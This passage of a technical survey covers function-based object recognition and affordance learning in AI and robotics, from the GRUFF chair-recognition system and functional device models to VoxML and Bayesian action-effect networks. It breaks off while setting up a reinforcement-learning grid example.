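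Each test also gives the surviving parts a score between zero and one for how well they fit. The program combines these into an overall score for the object. To count as a conventional chair, an object has to score above a threshold on each required function. If no part of the object can perform a required function, the overall score may fall to zero and the program abandons that branch. One object can qualify under several branches with different scores.

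Stark and Bowyer covered ways of combining the evidence in a companion paper with Lawrence Hall. The choice of method matters. If the program multiplied the scores, an object with 0.9 for its seat and 0.8 for its stability would score 0.72 as a conventional chair. If its back then scored 0.9, its total as a straight-back chair would fall to 0.65, although the back is further evidence that it is a chair. Bowyer's *Object Recognition Based on Functionality* also lists a 1995 paper on learning "membership functions", the curves that convert a measurement such as seat height into a score, so these curves did not have to remain hand-written.

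### What counts as a mistake

Stark and Bowyer tested GRUFF on 101 shapes made by several people, who labelled each one as a chair or not by intuition. GRUFF accepted 37 of the 38 chairs. The one it missed had no continuous surface of the right width and depth to sit on. GRUFF rejected 46 of the 63 other objects and accepted the other 17 as chairs.

GRUFF therefore agreed with the designers on 83 of the 101 shapes, or about 82 per cent. In 17 of the 18 disagreements, it accepted a shape that the designers had not classed as a chair. One of these was a waste bin. Turned upside down, it has a flat surface at a reasonable height and stands firmly, so a person could sit on it. The other 16 could also be positioned to offer a seat and stable support, and several had a back as well.

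Whether these are errors depends on whether one thinks GRUFF was recognising functions or affordances. The bin affords sitting to an adult, but its function is still to hold rubbish. A program given only an object's shape has no information about what the maker intended or how people normally use the object. Gelman and Bloom's newspaper hats present the same problem. Most of the 17 are still good answers for someone who needs a seat. GRUFF would presumably also accept a tree stump 45 centimetres high if the top was wide enough.

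So GRUFF is better described as a detector of affordances for a typical adult, because its ergonomic limits assume an adult's body. Under those limits, a 20-centimetre stool is probably too low to be a conventional chair, although it would be ideal for a two-year-old. Someone could fix this by writing a second set of limits for toddlers, and the design makes that easier by keeping the limits in a list where a person can find and change them. GRUFF can also rescale an object before testing it, by comparing its overall volume with that of a typical straight-back chair. That would help with a drawing in the wrong units, but it discards the size information needed to judge whether a seat suits a toddler.

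Stark and Bowyer do not describe a separate test set for the 1991 figures, so it is unclear how much they adjusted the program while looking at these 101 shapes. The pattern held as the system grew. In *Indexing Function-Based Categories for Generic Recognition*, they ran it on more than 250 objects, and it differed from human judgement mostly on objects that could serve a function in some novel position. In *GRUFF 3* (1994), Melanie Sutton joined them to extend the system to dishes, which required only one new kind of test, for enclosure. They ran the extended system on over 200 shapes.

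That is decent evidence that a small set of tests can cover many categories. But furniture and dishes are favourable cases, because most of them work by staying still and having the right shape. Recognising scissors would require a test for movement, and recognising a candle would require one for wax.

### The Balans chair

The Balans chair, a Norwegian design of the late 1970s, is the standard hard case for functional definitions. Its seat slopes forward, and a lower pad supports the sitter's shins or knees to prevent sliding. It usually has no back. Ho estimates that it is perhaps 90 per cent dissimilar to an ordinary chair.

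Stark and Bowyer's description of GRUFF suggests roughly how it would process a Balans chair, though they do not publish a trace for one. The sloping pad is about the right size for a seat, so it passes the first test for a conventional chair. Because the pad isn't level, the program calculates how to tilt the whole chair to level it. Tilted this way, the chair touches the ground along only one edge of its frame. The program must then let it settle until at least three points touch, which makes the seat slope again, so the chair probably fails as a conventional chair.

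The program then moves to its Balans branch, which instead requires a seat rest and a knee support, each with its own limits. The sloping pad and the lower pad meet these requirements, so the program classifies the object correctly. An armchair would score zero on this branch because it has no knee support.

GRUFF recognises both chairs, but only because Stark and Bowyer wrote two separate definitions. Ho objects that these definitions rely on visual features and do not capture what the chairs have in common. Ho's program, part of a 1987 doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin, used one functional definition to identify both as things that serve as a chair.

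The complaint is partly justified. Stark and Bowyer had to know about Balans chairs before GRUFF could recognise one, and a new way of supporting a sitter would need a fifth branch. The overturned bin shows that GRUFF can recognise very different objects as seats, but only for the postures it has definitions for. A single definition might cover postures its author never thought of.

According to Stark and Bowyer, however, Ho's program analysed only an idealised two-dimensional cross-section of the object and assumed that the object was already upright, whereas GRUFF had to find the upright position itself, in three dimensions. A cross-section from front to back would also not show whether a chair might topple sideways. Stark and Bowyer report no test of the two programs on the same shapes, so their results do not show how much accuracy a single definition would gain or lose.

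Separate definitions also have a practical use that Ho does not address. A program that has matched a knee support to a particular surface has already located where the sitter's knees go, so the two-definition system is arguably closer to passing Ho's test of using an object. The best arrangement would probably be a general definition of supporting a seated body, with the postures as special cases. But this needs some representation of the body itself, which GRUFF has only as limits on sizes and angles.

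In 1989, Mauro DiManzo and colleagues instead tied function to planning. According to Bicici and St. Amant, the group held that a tool's function is hard to separate from the plans it belongs to, since tools and plans develop together. From top to bottom, the four levels of their design were tasks and plans, objects, basic functions expressed through simple geometry, and geometric constraints. Small expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules in a narrow subject) would evaluate each function. A prototype was still under construction in 1991, according to Stark and Bowyer.

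### Where the approach broke

GRUFF received a complete and accurate model of every object, including the sides that a camera would not see. Stark and Bowyer called this input "ideal" and named incomplete models, built from a single view or a partly hidden object, as a next step. The seat test depends on knowing the edges of a flat surface, but a real chair may have a curved cushion with a coat over it. In 1998, Dongsung Kim and Ramakant Nevatia got functional definitions to work on images of real scenes, so that a robot could find desks and doors. Bicici and St. Amant note that the method assumed flat surfaces and objects in a standard position. It used the things visible through an open door as one piece of evidence for the door.

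Another limitation was that a person had to think of the tests. Learning could tune their limits, and Winston's program could derive physical rules from functional ones, but both started from a definition that a person had supplied. Writing such a definition is difficult because objects with different shapes can serve the same function. According to Bicici and St. Amant, a hammer, a screwdriver and a shoe can all do some hammering, so a person defining hammering has to anticipate all of them or find what they share. The cup rules overlooked even the common paper cup.

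Bowyer and Stark (1993) observed in *Beyond pure static shape in function-based object recognition* that all function-based systems published by then took only a static shape as input. An oak chair and a rubber chair of the same shape would pass the same tests, although the rubber one might fold under a sitter. Scissors and folding chairs pose a related problem because their function depends on moving parts. Bowyer lists a 1995 paper that extended the work to articulated objects.

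Stark (1994), in *Recognizing Object Function Through Reasoning About 3-D Shape and Dynamic Physical Properties*, addressed the material problem by having the program test its guesses. The program used an object's shape to infer a possible function and plan a test, such as pushing down on the part that looks like a seat. Bicici and St. Amant describe simulated experiments with rubber and oak chairs. The program applied a force, checked whether the object stayed stable and how much it deformed, then changed the force or the orientation and checked again until the score settled above or below a threshold. Sutton, Stark and Bowyer (1998), in *Function from visual analysis and physical interaction*, used this approach in GRUFF-I, a system that planned interactions with furniture and dishes.

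This was an improvement, because strength and stiffness often aren't visible. But the program used the interactions only to check a classification. Pushing on a seat helped it establish that the seat would hold a person, though it still couldn't lower a body onto the seat or notice that the sitter's feet didn't reach the floor. By Ho's four tests, GRUFF did well at recognising, could give part of an explanation by pointing to the seat and the back, and hardly attempted using or inventing.

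### Simulating a sitter

Ho describes a hiatus in this kind of work, followed by new papers from the 2000s onwards. Several of these papers replaced lists of tests with a simulated person.

Helmut Grabner, Juergen Gall and Luc Van Gool's *What makes a chair a chair?* (2011) is the best-known example. Their method places a model of a sitting human body at different positions in a 3D reconstruction of a scene and tests whether the body rests against surfaces without passing through them. It learned what a good fit looks like from a few chairs and transferred well to benches and sofas. Grabner and colleagues used it to supplement ordinary recognition by appearance. Their input was the kind of 3D data that depth cameras or a series of photographs can provide, which is much closer to real conditions than GRUFF's input.

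Simulating a body also removes the need for separate rules about height, depth and legroom, because all three must be suitable for the body to fit. To judge a seat for a toddler, one could in principle shrink only the body, which is close to what Warren's leg-length ratio does for stairs. The Balans chair is still difficult, because a body in the usual sitting pose would probably hit the knee pad with its shins, so the system would need a kneeling pose as well. This second pose would replace Stark and Bowyer's second definition, but a pose seems easier to supply than a set of limits, and a system might even search for poses itself.

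Recognising a tool by its function involves how it moves as well as its pose. Zhu, Zhao and Zhu, at the University of California, Los Angeles, represented a tool by the part a hand would grasp, the part that would act on the target, an imagined movement, and physical quantities such as force. Their system learned a task such as cracking a nut from a single video, recorded with a camera that also measures distance. It could then choose the best tool from a new set of objects, even if they were all stones. GRUFF could establish that an object had the shape of a chair, whereas this system estimated how well each candidate would do the job.

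Written definitions still have a role alongside simulation. Pomarlan and Bateman, in *Embodied Functional Relations*, argue that purely symbolic accounts of containment and support fail because they ignore that agents with bodies use these ideas to describe a physical world. They keep an abstract description of each relation and connect it to models that can generate arrangements and movements of objects in a simulator, or recognise existing ones. Some such combination seems necessary, because a simulation can show that an overturned bin would hold a person up, but someone still has to specify that this is the property to test for.

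## Explicit models of how an object achieves its purpose

GRUFF could find the seat and legs of a chair, but it did not represent how the legs support the seat. People who design and repair machines need that kind of knowledge, because a machine usually fails when one step in its operation fails. In the 1980s several AI researchers began writing down these steps, linking a device's parts to the states it passes through and the result its makers wanted.

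### A kettle, step by step

B. Chandrasekaran's group at Ohio State University developed a format called *functional representation*. Each entry names a function and points to the chain of states that achieves it. *Putting Functional Knowledge on Firmer Ground* (Chittaro, Tasso and Toppano, 1994) reproduces an entry for a reaction wheel on the Hubble Space Telescope. The wheel contains a spinning rotor, and the telescope turns when the rotor's speed changes. The entry lists the wanted result (a change in the telescope's angular momentum), a condition (a control signal), a starting state (a rotor already spinning fast) and an unwanted side effect (heat in the bearing). It also points to descriptions of the behaviours that produce the result and the heat.

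An automatic kettle makes a simpler example. Suppose it holds a litre of water at 20 °C and has a 3-kilowatt heating element. Its entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the kettle |
|---|---|
| Given | The kettle is upright and plugged in, and its lid is shut |
| Provided | A litre of water at 20 °C, and somebody presses the switch |
| To make | Water at 100 °C |
| By | The chain of states below |
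| Side effect | Steam and warm air in the kitchen |

The chain would run roughly as follows.

1. The switch closes and connects the element to the mains.
2. Current flows through the element, about 13 amps at 230 volts.
3. The element's resistance turns electrical energy into heat, at 3,000 joules a second.
4. The water warms. A litre needs about 4,190 joules for each degree, so 80 degrees takes some 335,000 joules, or a little under two minutes if no heat escapes.
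5. The water boils, and steam reaches a metal strip near the switch.
6. The strip bends as it heats up, and opens the switch.

Each link needs a justification, which is a physical law for step 3 and the function of a part for step 6. The strip could have its own entry, with bending as the result and the unequal expansion of its two bonded metals as the explanation.

A program with this entry can answer the kind of question about a kettle that GRUFF could not answer about its chairs, such as what happens if someone leaves the lid open. It follows the steps until one fails. Most of the steam escapes before it reaches the strip, so step 6 doesn't happen and the kettle keeps boiling.

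Some functions fit the format badly. Many kettles also have a cut-out that disconnects the element if there is no water. If the kettle is used carefully, the cut-out never operates, so a record of what normally happens would leave it out. Stating its function requires describing what would happen without it.

### Keeping the purpose out of the parts

The chain is only as good as its descriptions of the parts. For example, describing the kettle's switch as "when the switch is closed, current flows through the element" is correct only if the rest of the circuit works. It is false if the plug is out or the element has burnt through.

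Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown, at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, ruled out such descriptions. Under their principle of *no function in structure*, the description of a part must not presuppose the function of the whole. A description of the switch should state only that it has almost no resistance when closed and lets no current through when open. Whether any current flows has to follow from all the parts together. The advantage is that the same description of the switch works in a kettle, a lamp or a broken kettle.

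The rule comes from qualitative physics, which Brown and de Kleer (1984) set out in *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*. This approach describes change by tracking whether quantities are rising, falling or steady, without their exact values. De Kleer's program EQUAL applied it to electronic circuits. According to Murdock's (1997) summary, EQUAL took a qualitative description of a circuit's structure and worked out its output or possible outputs. The kettle shows why there may be more than one possible result. Heat from the element raises the water's temperature, and heat escaping through the walls lowers it. If a program has only the directions of these effects, it can't determine which is larger, or whether the water will ever boil.

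From the parts alone, a program could learn that the kettle heats water, warms the kitchen, steams up the window and makes a noise, but even more precise numbers would not show which of these effects is its purpose. On Larry Wright's account of function, that depends on why people make kettles, so someone has to add the purpose to the model.

Chittaro and colleagues define function as the relation between a system's behaviour and the goals its designer assigned to it. They thought that formats like Chandrasekaran's mixed behaviour and goals too freely. An author could arrange knowledge in the fields in almost any way, which made it hard for a program to check the parts of an entry against one another and for anyone to reuse them. They also considered a scheme that Lind used in 1982 to describe a reactor's cooling system. It had a fixed vocabulary of roles, such as storage, transport and barrier,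 and kept function separate from the rest of the description. However, Lind had chosen the roles by looking at particular systems, so they might not suit others.

They derive their own roles from equations that hold across several branches of physics. Voltage, water pressure and mechanical force are all types of *effort*, while electric current, water flow and velocity are all types of *flow*. A part that links effort to flow through a resistance, such as a wire or a pipe, is a *conduit*. In the kettle, the mains supply is a *generator* of effort, the element is a conduit, and the water is a *reservoir* of heat. An open switch is a conduit with infinite resistance, which they call a *barrier*.

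The roles combine into processes. A transporting process, for instance, needs a generator and at least one conduit in series. Its precondition is an effort greater than zero, and its effect is a flow greater than zero. For the kettle the flow is

*f* = *e*/*R*

so 230 volts across an element of 17.6 ohms gives about 13 amps. With a barrier in the series, the process becomes a blocked one and the flow is zero. A program can search the network of roles for such patterns and list the processes that the device could support. It can also record how they interact. One process may cause another, regulate it, as turning a tap changes the flow through a pipe, or support it, as a fuller kettle has a greater capacity to hold heat. The designer's goals come in only as the model builds up from roles to processes and larger phenomena.

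These engineering models do well on explanation, one of Ho's four tests, and are useful for repairing or redesigning a device. But they offer little help in recognising a device, because they start from a list of its parts and connections. A robot that sees an unfamiliar kettle through a camera has no such list, and it could not work out from the entry above where to put its gripper.

### Ho's general notation

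Ho wanted one notation that would cover boxes, chairs and jet engines, and also the motives of the people who use them. The notation had to be conceptual, meaning that it states knowledge in a language a program can reason with, and causal, meaning that it spells out the steps by which one thing brings about another. It also had to be grounded, meaning that its definitions eventually end in something other than more words. A dictionary that defines "location" as "position" and "position" as "location" is not grounded. Ho therefore builds a list of notions, including location, time and gravity, into the system from the start.

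Functions in this scheme involve goals, states and causes. Goals come in levels. A jet engine produces thrust, thrust moves the aeroplane, and a passenger may be on the aeroplane to visit friends, which satisfies a basic need for company. States matter because nothing would have a function in a world where nothing changed. Causes change states, but usually only when preconditions hold. For example, a released cup falls only where there is gravity.

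Ho used the notation of *conceptual dependency*, which Roger Schank devised in the 1970s to represent the meanings of sentences. Schank and Robert Abelson's version has eleven basic acts, including ATRANS, a transfer of possession, and PTRANS, a movement from one place to another. "The woman took a book" and "I gave the woman a book" both become an ATRANS of a book to the woman, and differ only in who acts. The notation can also represent causes that a sentence leaves implicit. "John grew the plants with fertilizer" becomes a PTRANS of fertilizer to the plants by John, which causes the plants to get bigger.

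Ho's version, CD+, mainly adds *elaborations* and *structure anchors*. An elaboration breaks an act into finer steps, down to body movements if necessary. A structure anchor is a model of an object's shape that the object's name points to, such as a scale drawing of a box or a jointed figure of a person. Schank's diagrams contained the word "box" but did not give the box's width.

Ho's main example is a box, A, that rests on another box, B, of the same size. Say that both are cubes 40 centimetres across. The entry for what B does has these pieces:

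- **The anchor.** A drawing shows both boxes in position. A few statements in logic go with it, such as that B is on the ground and is hard, but the list is incomplete because the drawing holds the rest.
- **The factual statement.** The state of B *enables* A to stay 40 centimetres up. Ho writes "stay" as a PTRANS from a place to the same place.
- **The counterfactual statement.** If B ceased to exist, that would *cause* A to fall to the ground. Ho has a special act, EXTRANS, for things that come into or go out of existence.
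- **The elaboration of "fall".** A makes a small PTRANS downwards and repeats it until it reaches the ground.

The bundle is named Support, so other entries can use that word without repeating the contents. Describing the kettle's cut-out required the counterfactual statement, which specifies what would happen if the part were missing.

A planning program could use the entry to work backwards from a goal to an action. If the goal is for A to be 40 centimetres up, the action is to put something like B underneath. A person who stands on B can see further, and Ho adds the wish to see further to the entry as a goal. The program could then work backwards from "wants to see over the crowd" to "stand on a box".

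The entry for Support does not include the conditions under which B can support A. A separate rule covers these, using the same physics as GRUFF's stability test. A stays put only if its centre of mass is above the top of B. When A is 25 centimetres off centre, its centre of mass is 5 centimetres beyond B's edge and A falls. The rule also indicates the remedy, which is to push A back by more than 5 centimetres. Ho writes the rule in the same notation as everything else, so other reasoning can use it.

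A chair is much harder to model, because people shift about in chairs. Ho models the sitter as a jointed figure in profile. Standing tenses all four main joints, sitting on a box tenses two, and leaning back in a chair lets all four relax. The entry for a chair lists eleven postures, from sitting upright to folding the lower legs back under the seat, and a good chair must not tip over in any of them. A chair with a solid base fails one, because the sitter can't fold their legs under the seat.

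Ho criticised GRUFF for giving the Balans chair a separate definition, but the chair is also a problem for Ho's own approach. Ho says that the jointed figure can't show how the chair works, because that depends on back muscles that can relax without the torso falling backwards. Ho's 1987 program recognised a Balans chair to which Ho had added a back. A single definition may still be better, but the Balans chair, the standard hard case, is not evidence for it.

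The approach again looks strongest for explanation. The jet engine's entry runs from air entering the compressor, through the combustion chamber and the turbine, to the exhaust that pushes the engine forward. If air couldn't get from the compressor to the combustion chamber, a program could follow the links to work out that no air would leave the exhaust and the engine would not move, and it could explain why step by step.

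However, Ho reports no running program that uses CD+ and no robot that acts on it, and describes most of the objects in the examples as relatively simple toys. Several of the elaborations are written in English. Researchers did build the older notation into programs that answered questions about stories. Schank and Abelson's best-known structure was a *script* for eating in a restaurant. When told that a customer left without paying, a program with that script could generate a question about whether the kitchen had run out of food.

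Ho argues that CD+ is general because natural language can describe functions and conceptual dependency can represent most of natural language. That shows at most that people could write CD+ entries for these functions. English can also describe nearly every function, but an English description does not enable a machine to use a spear.

Ho proposes that a small robot could build the script itself by following a diner into a restaurant and watching. Other groups had learned similar cause-and-effect graphs from video of people in rooms picking up telephones and using water coolers, but Ho notes that nobody had yet tried this with the restaurant. Ho also expects a good stock of entries to narrow the search for new designs, which seems plausible, though Ho offers no test of it.

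### A dictionary entry for a plate

James Pustejovsky and Nikhil Krishnaswamy approached the problem through the meanings of words. A person can follow the instruction "Put the apple on the plate" as it stands, but an animator would also need to know which way up the plate is, where on it the apple goes and how the hand should move. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2016) describe VoxML, a language for recording such facts so that a program can turn a sentence into a moving 3D scene.

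A VoxML entry for an object records its rough shape, parts and symmetries, along with two kinds of possible action. *Gibsonian* affordances are actions the object's shape allows, such as grasping or lifting it. *Telic* affordances, from the Greek *telos* (purpose), are what the object is for. *Multimodal Semantic Simulations of Linguistically Underspecified Motion Events* (2016) gives "grasp" as a Gibsonian affordance of a cup and "drink from" as a telic one. In this report's terms, a telic affordance is a function, so VoxML distinguishes function from affordance, whereas Ho's notation deliberately does not.

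Entries also record an object's *habitat*, meaning the situation it has to be in before an action will work. The general form is

*C* → [π]*R*

or, in words, if the conditions *C* hold, then doing π always brings about the result *R*. For a plate, *C* is that the plate is the right way up, π is putting something on it, and *R* is that the plate holds the thing. A cup is a good illustration of why this matters. Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky (2022), in *Affordance embeddings for situated language understanding*, point out that a cup can slide when it is upright and roll when it is on its side.

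Entries for verbs are small programs. "Put" means to grasp an object, carry it to its destination, and let go. To act out the sentence about the apple, the software uses the plate's size and hollow shape to turn "on the plate" into a point in space, then runs "put" until the apple is there.

This gives VoxML a clearer claim than Ho's framework to pass the test of using, at least in a simulated world. It does less well at explaining. The entry for a plate specifies that putting an apple on it results in the plate holding the apple, but includes no causal steps that explain why, and nothing about what would happen if the plate were made of tissue paper. VoxML also represents the agent's body only roughly. Each entry records whether the object is bigger or smaller than the agent, usually a human adult, and whether the agent can move it, so it would not distinguish the two-year-old's stool from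 the adult's.

Even a detailed entry leaves gaps, such as how fast the cup moves in "slide the cup". Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky used their software to generate over 35,000 animations of events like this, varying the speed, path and other details, and eight people judged each one. A neural network then learned the values that people had found natural. It seems sensible to have the written entry specify what must be true and the network fill in the rest.

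They also tested whether the entries help with an unfamiliar object. They used the entries for 17 objects, including a cup, a knife, a banana and a table, to train a network to learn which habitats and affordances tend to occur together. They then removed each object in turn and had the system predict which of the others it was most like. Seven people had answered a similar question, and a prediction counted as correct if it fell in the same group as their answers. The best version was correct 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for standard word vectors, which represent a word by the words that appear near it in text, and 66.7 per cent for counting shared habitats and affordances.

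The result is encouraging but limited. The people agreed with one another only moderately, and the system was much less consistent than the headline figure suggests, since all five runs on an object were right in at most 40 per cent of cases. More importantly, the "unfamiliar" object still came with a written list of its habitats and affordances. The test shows that such a list is useful for comparing objects, but not how a robot would get one for an object it had just come across.

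In a demonstration, a simulated character called Diana encounters a bottle it has no name for. It says that it doesn't know what the object is but can grasp it like a cup, and then does so. This is a modest form of recognising an object by its function, and the simulation supplied the bottle's properties.

### The cost of writing it all down

An advantage of explicit models is that people and programs can inspect them. If a kettle won't switch off, a technician can see which step a diagnostic program identifies as faulty and disagree with it. In CFRL, a language that Chandrasekaran helped to design, an engineer writes a function as a chain of expected events, and software tests whether the simulated device produces that chain. Engineers can also reuse a good description of a switch or a heating element in models of thousands of devices, provided that it obeys the no-function-in-structure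 rule.

Engineers have applied some of these ideas in software that analyses designs for possible failures, which Bell (2004) discusses in *Representation of function*. The software simulates a system with a fault and uses labels for the system's functions to report the result in terms of purpose, for instance that the headlamps don't come on, instead of as a list of voltages. Bell considered the labels useful for systems with simple functions, and proposed a richer language for systems whose functions depend on complicated behaviour.

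The main objection is that none of the projects described here has written models for more than a small part of the everyday world. In 2016 Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy reported a library of 500 objects and only 10 verbs. Their published sample entry for an apple has placeholders where its affordances should be. By 2022 the standard library that Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky distributed with their software contained 23 objects with habitats and affordances, 8 verbs and 12 relations. The 500 and the 23 probably count different things, but even 500 objects would be too few for a robot to handle the contents of an ordinary kitchen cupboard and garage. Ho's paper covers a handful of objects in about forty pages.

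One answer is to have programs write the models. *Constructing Functional Models of a Device from its Structural Description* (Thadani and Chandrasekaran, 1994) proposes a method that starts from a description of an electrical circuit, determines the circuit's functions, and explains causally how the components' functions produce them. A program called CARNOT correctly inferred the function of 49 thermodynamic cycles from their structure, including every cycle of the type it handles in a standard textbook.

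These successes automate part of the work, but circuits and thermodynamic cycles are favourable cases because engineers already describe them with diagrams made of standard components, and a cycle can serve only a few purposes, such as generating power or cooling something. A shoe has no such diagram, and a program could not tell from its parts that it is for walking unless it also knew about feet, pavements and rain.

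Another possibility is to extract the knowledge from text. *An Abstract Specification of VoxML as an Annotation Language* (Lee, Krishnaswamy and Pustejovsky, 2023) adapts VoxML so that annotators can mark up sentences about people handling objects. This would turn ordinary descriptions into entries, but someone still has to annotate them. Language models can now draft such entries far faster than annotators can, so the labour of writing them is probably a weaker objection than it was when Ho's paper appeared. However, checking the drafts still takes a good simulator or tests with real objects, because errors can be easy to miss. For example, it may seem right that a plate holds whatever someone puts on it, but a paper plate won't hold a bowling ball.

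## Learning affordances from actions and their effects

People wrote GRUFF's limits on seat height and VoxML's entry for a plate, but a robot can also learn what objects offer by acting on them and recording what happens. Human infants seem to learn partly this way. The psychologist Eleanor Gibson thought that babies learn affordances by mouthing, shaking and reaching for things, because this shows them what changes when they act. *Affordances in psychology, neuroscience and robotics* (Jamone, Ugur and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which children and adults chose whether to push a hand through openings of various sizes. Every age group took the size of the opening into account, but children between 16 months and five years old were more likely to try impossible openings, and to touch an opening before giving up on it.

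A robot that explores like this can learn an *action-effect model*, which predicts what will happen if the robot applies a given action to a given object. In an early example from 2003, Paul Fitzpatrick, Giorgio Metta and colleagues had a humanoid robot tap toys and watch which way they moved. A toy car rolls along its length and a bottle rolls sideways, so the robot could learn which direction of tap sends each one rolling without being told about wheels.

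### Objects, actions and effects

Ardón, Pairet and colleagues, in *Building Affordance Relations for Robotic Agents*, reviewed the many ways in which roboticists had formalised affordances, and found that nearly all of them link an object, an action and the effect of that action on the object. The best-known version is by Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues (2007), in *To afford or not to afford*. They write an affordance as

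(effect, (entity, behaviour))

which means that the effect will follow if the agent applies the behaviour to the entity. "Entity" is deliberately broader than "object", since a slope or a doorway can also afford things. Gibson left the effect implicit, but Şahin and colleagues put it first because a robot usually starts from what it wants. If the robot wants something lifted, it can look up "lifted" and find the pairs of entity and behaviour that have produced that result.

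A robot's records might look like this after three trials:

| Entity | Behaviour | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Black can | Lift with right hand | Lifted |
| Blue can | Lift with right hand | Lifted |
| Blue box | Lift with left hand | Not lifted |

The robot cannot use these records to predict what will happen with a green can. It first has to notice that the black can and the blue can gave the same result, work out what they have in common, and replace them with "any can". It can also generalize over behaviours. If its left hand can lift cans too, the robot can switch hands without a new plan when its right hand is full. Pairs of objects and behaviours can also be equivalent, because walking across a road and swimming across a river both get the agent to the other side.

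This merging depends on the robot recognising that two effects are the same, which is difficult. In camera images, lifting a blue can appears as a blue patch moving up, and lifting a red can appears as a red patch moving up. Unless the robot already treats these as one effect, it has no reason to group the cans. Şahin and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem and leave it open. In practice, the designer usually decides in advance what counts as an effect. This takes much less work than specifying what a can is, but it still relies on human input and limits what the robot can discover.

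The triple contains no measurements of the robot's body and doesn't need them, because a weaker robot that tried the same lift would record different effects. The drawback is that the knowledge is specific to the robot that collected it. Şahin and colleagues accept this and place the affordance relation inside the agent. In this report's terms, they formalise an agent's representation of its affordances.

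Learning from effects can give a robot knowledge that category names would not. In *The learning and use of traversability affordance using range images* (2007), Uğur, Doğar and colleagues had a mobile robot with a laser scanner learn where it could drive in a room full of spheres, cylinders and boxes. A sphere rolls out of the way when the robot bumps it, but a box does not, so a robot that avoided every object would take needless detours.

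To plan, the robot has to chain such predictions, so that the effect of one action makes the next one possible. Mark Steedman's formalism, which Jamone and colleagues describe, does this by attaching conditions and consequences to each action. A door has to be open before anyone can go through it, and pushing a closed door opens it, so a program can infer that it should push the door first.

*Object-action complexes*, which Norbert Krüger and colleagues developed in a European project that began in 2006, each combine a motor program, a function that predicts the state of the world after the program runs, and a running measure of how often the prediction has come true. For example, a complex for pushing a stool might predict that the stool will slide. After each push, the robot compares the predicted state with the one it senses. If the stool slid in 45 of the last 50 pushes and toppled in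 the other five, the planner can use that 90% success rate to decide how much to rely on the prediction. Hand-written entries, such as VoxML's claim that a plate holds whatever someone puts on it, had no such record and stayed the same however often they turned out to be wrong.

### Montesano's network

Montesano, Lopes and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks*, gave the triple a probabilistic form, and published a fuller account in 2008. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables with arrows leading into it. Their network had three groups of variables:

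- **Action.** The robot could grasp, tap or touch an object.
- **Object features.** These were colour, shape and size.
- **Effects.** These included how fast the object and the robot's hand moved, and how long they stayed in contact.

A humanoid robot learned the network by acting on balls and boxes. The designers supplied the three actions, and the software sorted the measurements into a few levels, such as small, medium and big. The program first searched for the arrangement of arrows that best fit the trials, then filled in the tables by counting.

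Searching for arrows lets the robot discover which properties are irrelevant. Suppose objects come in four colours, two shapes and three sizes. With three actions, that makes 72 combinations, so 300 trials would give about four for each. If the data show that colour makes no difference to how objects move, the program can leave out the arrow from colour. That leaves 18 combinations with about 17 trials each, so the estimates are much better. Winston's cup program ignored the cup's owner because a person had written a definition that didn't mention owners, whereas Montesano's robot could learn from experience that a property is irrelevant.

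The robot can use the same tables in the network to answer several kinds of question. Suppose it has tried each action 20 times on balls and 20 times on boxes. The table shows invented counts of how often the object moved fast.

| Action | Ball | Box |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Tap | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Touch | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

To predict an effect, the robot reads along a row. If it taps a ball, the probability that the ball moves fast is 18/20, or 0.9.

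To choose an action, the robot reads down the column for the effect it wants. If it wants a ball to move fast, it should tap the ball. The same column helps it interpret what people do. If it sees a ball shoot away but the person's back hides their hand, and all three actions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person tapped the ball is 18/(2 + 18 + 4) = 0.75.

To recognise an object, it works backwards from what the object did. Suppose that the robot taps something in the dark and it moves fast. If balls and boxes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

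P(ball | tap, fast) = 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.82

If nine objects in ten are boxes, the same evidence gives a probability of only 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.33, that the object is a ball. A fast-moving object is then more likely to be a box.

Montesano and colleagues used this in imitation games. A person acted on an object, and the robot looked for an action and an object of its own that would reproduce the effect. A robot that copied only the arm movement would fail if the person had a ball and the robot had a box.

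This network did much of what Ho's test of using an object requires, at least with balls and boxes, and it is fairly easy to inspect. It was much worse at explaining, because it encodes that tapped balls move fast but not why. It also does not represent function. A robot could learn every effect of tapping, grasping and touching a cup without learning that the cup is for drinking from, because drinking is not one of its actions.

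The small repertoire of actions was typical of the field. *Action Generation Adapted to Low-Level and High-Level Robot-Object Interaction States* (Maestre, Mukhtar and colleagues, 2019) compared about two dozen lines of work on learned effects and found that designers usually supplied the actions and robots ran them without adjusting midway. Maestre and colleagues note that several robots in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response machines, failed because they carried out built-in actions in the wrong circumstances.

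Their own robot used a Bayesian network to choose each hand movement, after a person had guided its arm through the task one or more times. It heated a croissant by putting it in a pan and turning a stove on and off, and it could recover if someone moved the objects while it worked. Because the robot learned from demonstrations instead of exploring for itself, its movements were more flexible, but it needed more human help.

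### Affordances in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers usually describe its world as a set of states, a set of actions and a probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of arriving in state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. In the standard setup every action is available in every state, so driving forward is still an option for a robot facing a wall.

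Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, used affordances to remove such options. They start from an *intent*, which is the outcome that an action is supposed to have. Formally, the intent *I*ₐ(*s*) assigns probabilities to the states that the agent should end up in after taking action *a* in state *s*. The state and action belong to the affordance set if

*d*(*I*ₐ(*s*), *P*(· | *s*, *a*)) ≤ ε

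where *d* measures how much the intended probabilities differ from the real ones, and ε is the tolerance. The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences, so it is 0 when the two agree completely and 1 when they have nothing in common.

This definition separates what an agent can do from what it should do. In the paper's example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent with an upset stomach, because the action would still have its intended result. The upset stomach instead lowers the reward for making coffee.

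Consider a robot on a floor of six squares:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

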